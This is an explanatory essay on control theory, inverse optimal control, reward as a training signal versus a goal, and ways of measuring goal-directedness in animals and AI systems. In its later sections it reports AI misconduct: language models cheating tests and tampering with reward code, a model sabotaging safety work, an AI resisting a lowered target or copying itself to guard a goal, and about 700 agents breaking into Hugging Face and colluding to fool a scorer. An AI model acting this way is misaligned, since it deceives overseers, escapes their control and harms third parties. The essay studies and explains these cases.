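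A system can even have a Lyapunov function without following the steepest way down it. Suppose the two brain regions whose learning made the state circle around (0, 0) influence each other three times as strongly, and each variable also decays towards 0. Then x changes at a rate of −x − 3y, and y at a rate of 3x − y. The sum x² + y² now keeps falling, and the state spirals in. At (1, 0), the steepest way down is straight towards the centre, but the state moves sideways three times as fast as it moves inwards. Raising y still pushes x down while raising x pushes y up, so the regions share no potential. Someone who saw only that x² + y² was falling might conclude that the regions were working together to reduce it.

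*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* states that, under mild assumptions, all systems with a Lyapunov function can be written in one general form, which includes true gradient descent as a special case. Since the spiral and the cooling coffee can also be written in this form, writing an animal's behaviour this way doesn't show that the animal has an objective.

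### Kalman's inverse problem

A cost that includes effort makes a stronger claim, and in 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out when a feedback rule minimizes such a cost. As a simplified example, let x be how far a standing person leans from upright. Without correction, the lean grows at a rate of ax. The person corrects it by an amount u, so

x′ = ax + u, with u = −kx

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The lean then changes at a rate of (a − k)x, so the person returns to upright whenever k is greater than a. Suppose the cost at each moment is qx² + ru², where q is the weight on leaning and r is now the weight on effort. Engineers call the feedback rule that minimizes the total of such a cost a linear quadratic regulator. *Handling Control System Optimality* (2026) notes that both weights are normally positive.

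To find which weights would make a given k optimal, let Px² be the lowest possible total cost from a lean of x onwards. Under the best correction, the cost at each moment exactly matches the fall in the cost still to come:

qx² + ru² + 2Px(ax + u) = 0

Any other correction would make the left side positive. The left side is lowest when u = −(P/r)x, so k = P/r. Substituting P = kr and u = −kx gives

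q/r = k² − 2ak

With a = 1, this table shows the squared lean and squared effort, each added up over time, for a person who starts with a lean of 1:

| k | Total squared lean | Total squared effort | Required q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

A k of 3 is optimal for someone who gives leaning three times the weight of effort. A k of 1.5 also brings the person upright, but it would be optimal only if q were negative, meaning that the person benefits from leaning. It leads to more leaning and takes more effort than a k of 2, because the person corrects so weakly that the lean lasts longer. So some regulators work without being optimal for any sensible cost of this form.

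Mathematicians study costs with negative weights, as in *The regular indefinite linear quadratic optimal control problem* (2019). With a q of −0.75, though, the person could lower the total cost without limit by falling over, so a k of 1.5 is the best choice only among corrections that bring the person upright.

This test can rule out a cost only if the variable would move away from 0 without control. If a is −1, so that x drifts back to 0 without control, every positive k gives a positive q/r. For example, a k of 1.5 gives 5.25. A researcher who studied only such variables would always find a matching cost and might wrongly take that as evidence for optimization. For systems with several variables, *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a condition for whether a matching cost exists.

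A theorist can also change the form of the cost so that the behavior still counts as optimal. If people dislike moving quickly rather than making an effort, the cost might be (x′)² + 0.25x². The total cost from a lean of 1 is then 0.5 with a k of 1.5, compared with 0.625 for a k of 2 and 0.725 for a k of 1.2, and no other k gives a lower total than 1.5. For linear systems that change in discrete steps, *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that any stabilizing linear feedback rule is optimal for some positive quadratic cost, provided the cost may include products of x and u.

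The claim that a person minimizes some cost is therefore nearly empty, but the more specific claim that they minimize a weighted sum of squared lean and squared effort can be tested. In this simple model, the specific claim would be false if researchers nudged the person and found that their k was between a and 2a.

### What still differs

The two views disagree about where reference values come from. In a loss such as (x − r)², the reference r is a number in a formula. In perceptual control theory, it is a signal that a higher loop can change from moment to moment, so researchers should be able to find it. Barter and colleagues think that certain output neurons in the substantia nigra set reference values for the position of the body. To test this, researchers could hold those neurons at a new level of activity and then push the mouse's head. If the neurons set a reference value, the mouse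 should move to a new position and resist pushes away from it in any direction, whereas if they only drive muscles, it should move but not resist the pushes.

Another difference is that a controller has nothing to correct once the error reaches zero, whereas someone who minimizes a loss keeps looking for ways to lower it. Selinger's leg braces could test this. Suppose the braces helped people walk, so that their usual step rate took 20% less energy than normal and a faster rate took 30% less. After trying both, people who minimize energy should switch to the faster rate, but people who only keep their energy use from rising above normal should have no reason to switch. A defender of control could reply that the reference value for energy use is zero, but nobody can walk without using energy, so the error would never disappear and control would amount to minimization.

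Experiments on effort support both views. Selinger's walkers changed their steps to save energy even though they could already keep up with the treadmill, as we'd expect if people minimize a cost. De Rugy's participants worked all their muscles harder when only some could move the cursor. Perceptual control theory easily explains this, because it says the participants were controlling the cursor and not their effort.

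A loop can also oppose a new kind of disturbance, because it responds to the error and not to the cause. This distinguishes it from a memorized sequence of movements, but not from optimal feedback control, which also corrects unexpected errors. Both the loop and optimal feedback control can fail if the effect of an action reverses. Suppose the second person in the rubber-band task uses a joystick that suddenly starts moving the knot the wrong way. With the same gain as before, the knot's distance from the dot grows from 10 to 14.5 and then 20.8, because every correction increases the error. People can learn to use reversed controls, so something has to change the loop itself.

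In Powers's account of learning, which he called reorganization, connections in the control loops change at random when essential variables such as body temperature stay away from their reference values. The changes slow down as the errors shrink. This resembles the "twiddle" algorithm, which keeps random changes that lower a loss. Powers can deny that an animal calculates costs when it acts, but his theory still gives learning an objective, in the sense that connections change until a measure of error is low.

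### How well supported is perceptual control theory?

Much of the evidence comes from simple tasks in which the experimenter tells people what to control. Willett and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be specific to the rubber-band demonstration, though they mention two earlier studies of tracking tasks in which most people also misjudged what someone intended. A model that fits such a task shows that a control loop could produce the behaviour, but not that the brain contains the loop's parts. Body temperature, for example, would pass the test for a controlled variable even if Imeri is right that no part of the brain compares it with a target.

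Yin also seems to underestimate prediction. He argues that a thermostat couldn't control a room's temperature by predicting disturbances, however powerful its computer. But animals do more than correct errors that have already occurred. The rats that expected alcohol warmed themselves in advance, and Selinger's walkers seem to have learned to predict an efficient step rate. Yin can explain some anticipation by adding loops that control warning signs, such as the sight of smoke. That would explain the rats' behavior if the cue changed the reference value for body temperature, but he would still need to explain how the rats learned that change.

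Signals also take time to travel through the body, and delays can make feedback unstable. Suppose a loop subtracts its whole error at every step, but measures the error two steps late. An error of 10 becomes 0, then −10, −20, −20, −10, 10 and 30, and the swings keep growing. The loop could respond more gently, but it would then correct errors more slowly. A brain that combined delayed signals with a prediction of what its recent actions had done could respond quickly without the swings. Barter and colleagues think that neuroscientists have misunderstood how delays affect closed loops, and that the brain doesn't need internal models of physics. To be convincing, they would have to show that a loop with realistic delays and no prediction can match the speed and accuracy of real movements.

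Perceptual control theory has the same weakness as theories that allow any loss function. If a bee lands despite the wind, we can say that it controls its distance from the food. If it gives up, as one of the 14 bees did, we can say that it controls something else, such as how hard it has to fly. To avoid this, researchers would have to name the controlled variable, estimate the gain from one kind of disturbance, and then predict how strongly the animal will resist another. They would also have to fit a model that minimizes a loss to the same behaviour and compare the two models' predictions.

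## Does a trained system want what it was trained on?

To find out what a bee controls, researchers have to disturb it and watch what it does. Finding out what an artificial network pursues seems easier, because engineers write the training objective and can look it up. If Silver and colleagues are right that intelligent behaviour serves to maximize reward, the simplest inference is that a system that learned from reward will pursue reward.

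Evolution gives us a reason to doubt that a trained system wants what it was trained on. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the people it produced want food, sex and company, and many of them use contraception. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that machine learning could produce a similar mismatch. Training searches for a network that scores well on the training objective. A network might score well by comparing possible actions and picking the one that best serves some goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training adjusts the network based only on its outputs, so any goal that leads to good outputs during training can survive. In the worst case they described, a system understands that it is in training and behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change its goal.

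Suppose engineers train a robot to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always under a lamp in the left arm. A robot that seeks cheese, one that seeks lamps and one that always turns left all get the same reward on every run, so the engineers can't tell from the reward which one they have. They can find out by moving the cheese and the lamp separately.

By 2022 researchers had shown in simple games that a system can learn the wrong tendency and remain competent. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This doesn't show that the agent had a goal in Hubinger's sense, because an agent that had only learned to keep running right would have done the same.

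### Is reward what the learner seeks?

Hubinger and colleagues treated a mismatch between a system's goal and its training objective as a possible failure. In 2022 Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that we shouldn't expect the two to match, because reward changes a system without automatically becoming its goal.

A common training method illustrates his point. Suppose a robot turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number. θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. After each left turn, the training program raises θ by R × (1 − p), where R is the reward. If the robot turns left and finds cheese, R is 1, so θ rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. If it finds nothing, R is 0 and θ stays the same. The robot's network never receives R. Finding cheese makes the robot more likely to turn left again, but the calculation doesn't require the network to represent reward,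 let alone want it.

Turner points out that people don't cross the world to take cocaine, although their brains would register it as very rewarding. Proofs that a learner will reach the best possible behaviour assume that it tries everything. But someone who has never taken cocaine hasn't had the experience that would make her crave it, and what she already cares about gives her reasons to avoid it.

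*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees, and thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. He is clearly right about a system that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the best one. If it predicts a reward of 1 for tidying a room and 100 for tampering with its own reward counter, it will tamper with the counter. So the answer depends on the algorithm, and a brain could use more than one, with reward strengthening some habits and predictions of reward guiding some plans.

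### Evidence from language models

Language models weakened one of Turner's arguments. He had assumed that a learner knows nothing about reward when training starts, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But engineers train a language model to predict text, including text about AI systems that seek reward, before they use reinforcement learning. Turner conceded in 2025 that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably chooses the reward over the task when it can't have both.

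By 2025, language models often cheated at programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the answers the tests checked for. A model might do this because it seeks reward, or because it has learned to make tests pass and is indifferent to reward itself. A better test is to give a model the chance to alter its reward directly. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks at which it could cheat, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It altered the code in fewer than 1 in 500 trials. This counts against a strong, general desire for reward, though other parts of its training may have discouraged it from tampering.

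Another Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, suggests that the same reward can produce different tendencies. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which cheating earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in other situations, such as by sabotaging AI safety work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. Cheating earned reward in both versions, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Turner's account can explain it, because in that account what reward strengthens depends on how the model was thinking when it cheated.

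### Would a childhood value last?

If reward strengthens whatever led to it, a learner that meets many situations should acquire many tendencies. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which describes values as a bundle of learned tendencies, or shards, each active only in some situations. One shard might make a man help when he sees someone fall, while another makes him reach for his phone when he is bored. Marblestone and colleagues trace an animal's variety of goals to its many training objectives, but shard theory can explain that variety even with a single training objective.

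Byrnes also expects people to value many learned things besides reward. He thinks innate signals have a larger continuing role in determining those values than Turner and Pope think they do. In his theory, the steering subsystem keeps correcting what a person has learned throughout life.

Suppose a girl practises the piano because her parents praise her, and she comes to love it. At thirty she lives alone and nobody praises her playing. According to shard theory, her love of the piano could easily last, because it now leads her to choices that strengthen it, such as buying a piano and making friends with other musicians. On Byrnes's theory, her feelings should depend more on whether playing still brings something innately rewarding, such as company or satisfying her curiosity. If she values playing at 0.8 but each session now brings a reward of only 0.2, and her valuation moves halfway towards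 that reward each time, it will fall to 0.5, then 0.35, then about 0.28.

Shard theory and Byrnes disagree partly about degree. Later rewards can change a person in shard theory too, and Byrnes's corrections apply only to what she does or thinks about. If a humiliating recital had made her hate the piano, she might never play again and so never discover that she would now enjoy it. Researchers could compare adopted children whose new families encouraged music with those whose new families didn't. If the difference between the two groups had mostly vanished by middle age, that would favour Byrnes.

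AI developers would face different risks depending on which view is right. If reward continues to determine values, the reward has to stay well designed for as long as the system learns. If a system's early values lead it to act in ways that preserve them, the order of training matters more. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a trade-off. An AI whose desires keep changing with reward may learn to exploit flaws in that reward. Limiting the changes could help, but the AI's desires would then depend on accidents of its early training, and it might extend them to new situations in ways nobody intended.

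### Goals that can be satisfied

If brains regulate, a trained system's goal might be to keep something at a certain value rather than to increase it forever. Beren Millidge, who also worked on the reward-bases theory of how animals revalue salt, thinks such goals would make AI safer. In *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022), he argues that designers are unlikely to write exactly the right objective, and that a powerful optimizer will magnify any small mistake. An animal with a fixed reward for eating would eat itself to death if it had enough food. Real animals stop because, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, food loses its value as they fill up. Millidge suggests adding this kind of negative feedback to an AI's reward, so that success at one goal makes it turn to others.

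For example, an AI that gets 1 point for every paperclip always gains by making another. If its score is instead −(n − 100)², where n is the number of paperclips, the hundredth paperclip raises the score by 1 and the next lowers it by 1. Millidge adds in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that a system with a limited, easily reached goal has much less incentive to seek power.

Millidge accepts that the feedback has to be strong enough and start early enough. He thinks obesity is partly a failure of tuning, since evolution tuned human hunger for a world with less rich food. He also points out that the safety comes from the feedback, so rewriting the changing reward as one fixed function that takes hunger into account doesn't remove it. So we can't sort systems into dangerous maximizers and safe regulators, because an AI that maximizes −(n − 100)² is both.

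Millidge sees a further advantage in how easily the body changes an animal's goals. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever as soon as they needed salt, without any retraining. If an AI learned a separate value for each of its goals, people could change its behaviour just as quickly by changing how much weight each value gets. One reader objected that behaviours don't always mix well, because a driver who averages a left turn and a right turn goes straight ahead. To avoid this, the system would have to combine the values first and then choose one turn. A more serious difficulty is that a capable AI might try to stop people from changing what it wants, which the rats couldn't do.

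Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, recommends giving an AI several set points and penalizing it by the square of its deviation from each. Missing one goal by 4 units gives a penalty of 16, while missing four goals by 1 unit each gives a total of 4, so the AI should attend to whichever goal it has neglected most. He also argues that an AI that has reached its set points can rest, and has no strong reason to resist when people change them. But if an AI had made its target of 100 paperclips and people lowered the target to 50, destroying half the paperclips would reduce its score under the old target by 2,500. It would have a reason to resist the change unless its designers had also made it care about following the current target. Pihlakas assumes that the AI expects its targets to change, but it could expect a change and still resist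 it.

A regulator may also gather resources to protect its variable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that thieves will take 10 of the 100 paperclips, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 10² = 1. A guard who cut the risk to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by 0.9, and a fortress that cut the risk to 0.01% would reduce it by another 0.09. If hiring the guard added 0.5 to the loss and building the fortress added 5, the AI would hire only the guard. It would also build the fortress if doing so added almost nothing to the loss.

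A commenter on Pihlakas's post describes how this could happen. An AI that dislikes effort could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the dislike, and the copy would work tirelessly to make the paperclips more secure. Other goals wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the original could attend to them while the copy protected the paperclips. Pihlakas replies that making a copy takes resources and that a well-designed copy would share the original's other set points. He adds that people who order 100 paperclips usually want to take them away, so the AI wouldn't have to keep the number at 100. These design rules are sensible, but they are additions to the set point, and Pihlakas agrees that set points aren't sufficient for safety.

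*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying limited wants that AI systems may already have. If a model wants a high score from a grader, its developers could give it one, which might remove a reason to cheat. The post acknowledges that the model might then try less hard, and that the approach won't be enough once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity, because they might still take control.

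### Language models with set points

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep a level near a set point described to them, in 10 trials of 100 steps each. At every step the model saw all the earlier levels, actions and rewards, and chose how much to consume. Consumption raised the level, and a random change moved it up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than 10 units from the set point, it lost 10 points for every unit of the deviation.

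Both models usually succeeded when they had one level to control. When they had two independent levels, they often kept one near its target and let the other keep moving away from its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both well for about 40 steps, then let one rise until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it let one level rise about 300 units above its target, then began to consume 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and so on. That level finished 10,978 units above its target. Near the end, the model consumed 325 units, which earned it 325 points but lost it about 110,000.

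Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that such failures resemble runaway optimization. But a model maximizing its total reward wouldn't have accepted these losses, and a model maximizing only consumption could have asked for a million units at once, since the task as they describe it set no upper limit. Steps of 5 look more like the continuation of a number sequence. Similarly, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models start to imitate their own earlier answers. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, also suggest that a long, repetitive task may change a model's internal activity much as stress or boredom affects people. Researchers could test the imitation theory by hiding the history, which the models don't need because the current levels and the rules are enough to choose well. If the runaway behavior stopped,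 imitation would be the likely cause.

A different task rewarded the models for adding to two totals, with each added unit earning less as that total grew. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten available units into the same total at each of the last 90 steps, although by the end a unit added to the other total was worth about seven times as much. A hint about the need for balance helped but didn't prevent every failure.

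These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. Their experiment gave the models set points only in words, after training, so it shows that describing a set point to a system doesn't reliably give it the goal of keeping to that set point. To test Millidge's proposal, researchers would have to build the feedback into the reward during training, then check whether the system still stops at "enough" in new situations.

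*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a setup that could help show why a model drifts from its target. Five language models used a heater and a fan to follow a changing target temperature for about six hours, choosing an action every minute. Two could also test plans in a simulator that predicted the next 10 minutes. A model that drifts only when it lacks the simulator probably has trouble predicting the effects of its actions, while one that drifts even when the simulator predicts it will may no longer be following the goal.

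### How far the comparison with brains goes

Brains and artificial networks both have connections that change with experience, and in both, what the system seeks can differ from what trained it. People's use of contraception shows that such a gap is possible, but not how large it will be in a machine. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through genes that build a brain and its innate drives, whereas engineers adjust a network's connections directly and can test the network along the way.

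Language models begin by learning to predict text that people have already written. In Friston's theory, an animal reduces surprise partly by changing what it senses. A language model can't change its training text, so this stage of training never rewards it for making the world more predictable. The text describes hunger, love and ambition, but the model has no innate drives. When it later describes a goal, it may be repeating what people have written rather than stating one that guides its own actions.

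Byrnes's theory assumes that the learner never stops learning. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that a language model's knowledge is fixed once its training ends. If such a model acquires an odd goal, it will keep it, because no steering subsystem corrects it from day to day. Byrnes expects AI researchers to move eventually to systems that learn continuously, as brains do. If they don't need to, Marblestone says, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety.

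If Byrnes is right, designers will need a steering subsystem that leads an AI to care about people. Marblestone suggests looking for clues in animals, for instance by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton's hope that AI could have something like the maternal instinct, which lets a baby control a much more capable adult. But he warns that even if we fully understood how the brain steers itself, we might not know how to steer an AI far more intelligent than people.

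The comparison with animals also supports set points less than it seems to. A rat stops eating when it has had enough, but it couldn't do much to secure its future meals anyway, because it can't hire guards, copy itself or change its own hunger. People have similar set points and more power, and they have built granaries, armies and power stations partly to make sure they stay fed and warm.

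## How can one tell which goals, if any, a learned system has?

An AI whose goal is to make exactly 100 paperclips and one whose goal is to make as many as possible behave alike until they have made 100. Telling them apart before then would require evidence other than their behavior.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of making predictions the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that its goal is to win, without knowing anything about its code.

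If Dennett is right, we can say that a program has a goal without finding one stored inside it. Having a goal is then a matter of degree, depending on how much assuming the goal helps us predict what the system does. But his standard doesn't settle which goal to choose when several predict equally well, as with the robot that might have been seeking cheese, seeking lamps or just turning left. It also leaves open whether a goal that predicts well now will still do so when circumstances change, and what inside the system produces the behaviour.

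### Why behaviour is not enough

We can tell whether a robot seeks cheese or lamps by watching it in more situations. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of watching can remove. They divide a person or machine into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the system's skill and all its mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same actions.

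Suppose a rat can go left to some food or right to an empty corner, and it goes left. One explanation is that it wants food and plans perfectly:

| Action | Reward R | Reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to the food | 1 | −1 |
| Right, to the empty corner | 0 | 0 |

If the reward R is 1 for going left to the food and 0 for going right, a rat that plans perfectly goes left. But the rat might instead hate food, so that its reward is −R, and have a perverse planner that always picks the worst option. It then also goes left, because −1 is less than 0. If we move the food to the right, both rats go right. The two explanations predict the same behavior in every possible situation, because the perverse planner reverses a reward that is already reversed.

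Choosing the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. One is that a person wants to do exactly what she does, which implies that a chess player who loses wanted to lose. A sensible explanation would need a longer program because it would have to include thousands of details about her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

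The mirror-image case matters if we want to help the rat, even though engineers treat maximizing R and minimizing −R as equivalent. We should bring more food if the rat wants R and take the food away if it wants −R.

To choose between such explanations, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. If we assume that a system picks good options more often than bad ones, we can rule out the perverse planner. If we assume that its reward depends on outcomes such as food, rather than on the actions themselves, we can rule out the chess player who wanted to lose. People often make such assumptions about one another, and different people's assumptions usually agree. These assumptions are reasonable for rats too, but riskier for an AI whose mistakes may not resemble ours.

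We may also be able to identify a system's goals by looking inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She might want to win money and think her cards are better, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that his cards are better. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calculated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when that chance was high or low. But we would first need to be sure that the part labelled "chance of winning" really estimated that chance. Researchers who look for value in the orbitofrontal cortex have the same problem.

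### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse starts between two squares, sees which one has cheese, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The researcher proposes an objective for the mouse, called a utility function, that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

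The researcher next predicts what a mouse with this goal would do. Real animals make mistakes, so the model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's utility and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The model mouse is otherwise as random as possible. It moves at random when β is 0 and almost always gets the cheese when β is very large. The researcher picks the β that best predicts the real mouse's behavior. Here β is about 0.69, which gives the model mouse an 80% chance of getting the cheese.

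Finally, the researcher compares this prediction with random guessing. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

- With the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

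A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that researchers could give such a mouse a negative score instead. This would distinguish mice that approach cheese from mice that avoid it, but it wouldn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A mouse that hates cheese but always chooses the actions that serve its goals worst still goes to the cheese, so it gets the same score as one that loves cheese.

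The method can also search many utility functions for the one that predicts best, but the result may be narrower than the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in a small grid, widening the goal from one square to four. The best agent's score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. (These scores are larger than the mouse's because they add up over many moves.) When they searched instead for the best-predicting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its moves better than the real one did. If someone blocked those squares, an agent that sought all four should head for another, which the narrower goal would fail to predict.

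The score also depends on which variables the researcher considers. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. If the researcher leaves out the variable that matters, the score will be misleadingly low. The method also can't always distinguish a means from an end. If a delivery robot can affect its owner's income only by delivering parcels, it will score at least as high for parcels as for income.

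### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and 25% of the time the mouse slips and goes the opposite way from the one it tried. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, trying to go left gets the cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese should then switch to the left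 once it has had time to learn about the ice, while a mouse with a habit of going right won't.

This is a better test of a goal than watching a system in familiar conditions, but it excludes some systems that regulate. An ordinary thermostat won't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. The fixed control loop that made its error worse when a joystick reversed would fail for the same reason, even though it would pass the test for a controlled variable. Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. Their definition also generally excludes a network that no longer learns, but includes the training process that produced it.

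I think this definition is awkward to apply to trained networks. A language model's connections may stay fixed after training, yet it can read that a command now has the opposite effect and stop using it. Whether it adapts should be tested separately for each kind of change. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the definition gives only a yes or no, and that the answer depends on which parts of a model the researcher labels as mechanisms. Their own score is graded, but it covers only the conditions in which it was measured. A researcher could combine the two approaches by fitting a utility function before changing the ice and checking how well it predicts the mouse's choices afterwards. Even this wouldn't distinguish R from −R, because the perverse mouse would adapt in exactly the same way.

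*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes both MacDermott's definition and attempts to find goals inside a network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The results do depend on a researcher's choices, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but a measurement of its speed relative to the road can still be right or wrong.

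### Tests on language models

Researchers can ask language models about their preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a single utility function could describe a model's choices across many scenarios. They report that such a function fits the choices of more capable models better.

A simple version of such a test checks whether a single utility scale fits a model's choices. Suppose the model chooses outcome A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Under a common formula, the difference in utility is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If one scale fits, the gap between A and C should be about 2, and the model should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If it chooses C half the time, the scale doesn't fit. We can also offer the model a gamble with an even chance of A or C. If the utilities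 are 2, 1 and 0, and the model treats gambles as expected utility theory requires, it should choose the gamble over B about half the time.

Passing these tests would show that the model's answers are consistent, but not that the model pursues the outcomes it chooses in those answers. A capable model might answer consistently because it has learned which outcomes people generally prefer.

Critics also object that such preferences shift with wording, and averaging can hide this. If a model always picks the first option and researchers average its answers over both orders of each pair, every outcome wins half the time, so a utility function that gives them all the same value fits perfectly. A model that strongly preferred A under one wording and B under another could also look indifferent. Researchers should therefore test whether utilities fitted to choices under one set of wordings predict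 choices under another. They could then give the model a task in which its choice has consequences, such as dividing a limited budget between the same outcomes.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) studies what models do rather than what they say they prefer. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities for a goal it has been given, which separates a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Suppose a model is told to build a tall tower. Tests of its separate skills show that it could reach a height of 10, stacking blocks at random reaches 4, and the model reaches 7. One way to score it is (7 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.5, meaning that it achieved half the improvement over random stacking that its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and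 found that most weren't fully goal-directed. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its internal representations. The researchers first checked what the agent could do, then changed its environment. Its behaviour held up when the changes left the task equally hard and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. Its behaviour changed when the task got harder and when the researchers added irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The first results fit an agent with a goal, but the response to irrelevant cues is what we would expect if how a situation looks partly triggers the agent's behaviour.

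The researchers also used probes, small programs that try to decode information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. Successful decoding wouldn't prove that the agent uses this information. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the activity to encode a different goal location and check whether the agent went there.

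### A motive for 700 agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the tests' automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

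Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so answers would have been of little use to them. Before the attack, most of their messages to one another were about ways to fool the scorer, and their written reasoning often mentioned this aim. Dennett would accept inferring a motive this way, because the motive makes sense of what the agents did. If they had this motive, they should also have lost interest if the attack revealed nothing about the scorer. Activity did fall when no useful results appeared, but this is weak support because many of the agents' runs had also ended by then.

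The motive is also only a means to something else. The simplest proposal, that each agent's only goal was to pass its own test, explains why an agent would study the scorer, but not why some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. Some of them were unlikely to pass anyway and so had little to lose, but that goal still gave them no reason to take the risk. A goal of helping as many agents as possible to pass would fit better. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Andrew Hall describes the agents' focus on collective over individual goals as one of the most striking findings. Yet one agent gave up a risky experiment after estimating that the chance it would help was below 5% and the risk to the agent's own test was perhaps over 20%.

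Competing tendencies can explain both kinds of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may also have treated one another's requests as instructions. This resembles shard theory, in which different situations activate different learned tendencies. I think this explanation fits the evidence better than a goal of passing one's own test, but it is also easier to fit to any result, because nobody measured the strength of each tendency in advance.

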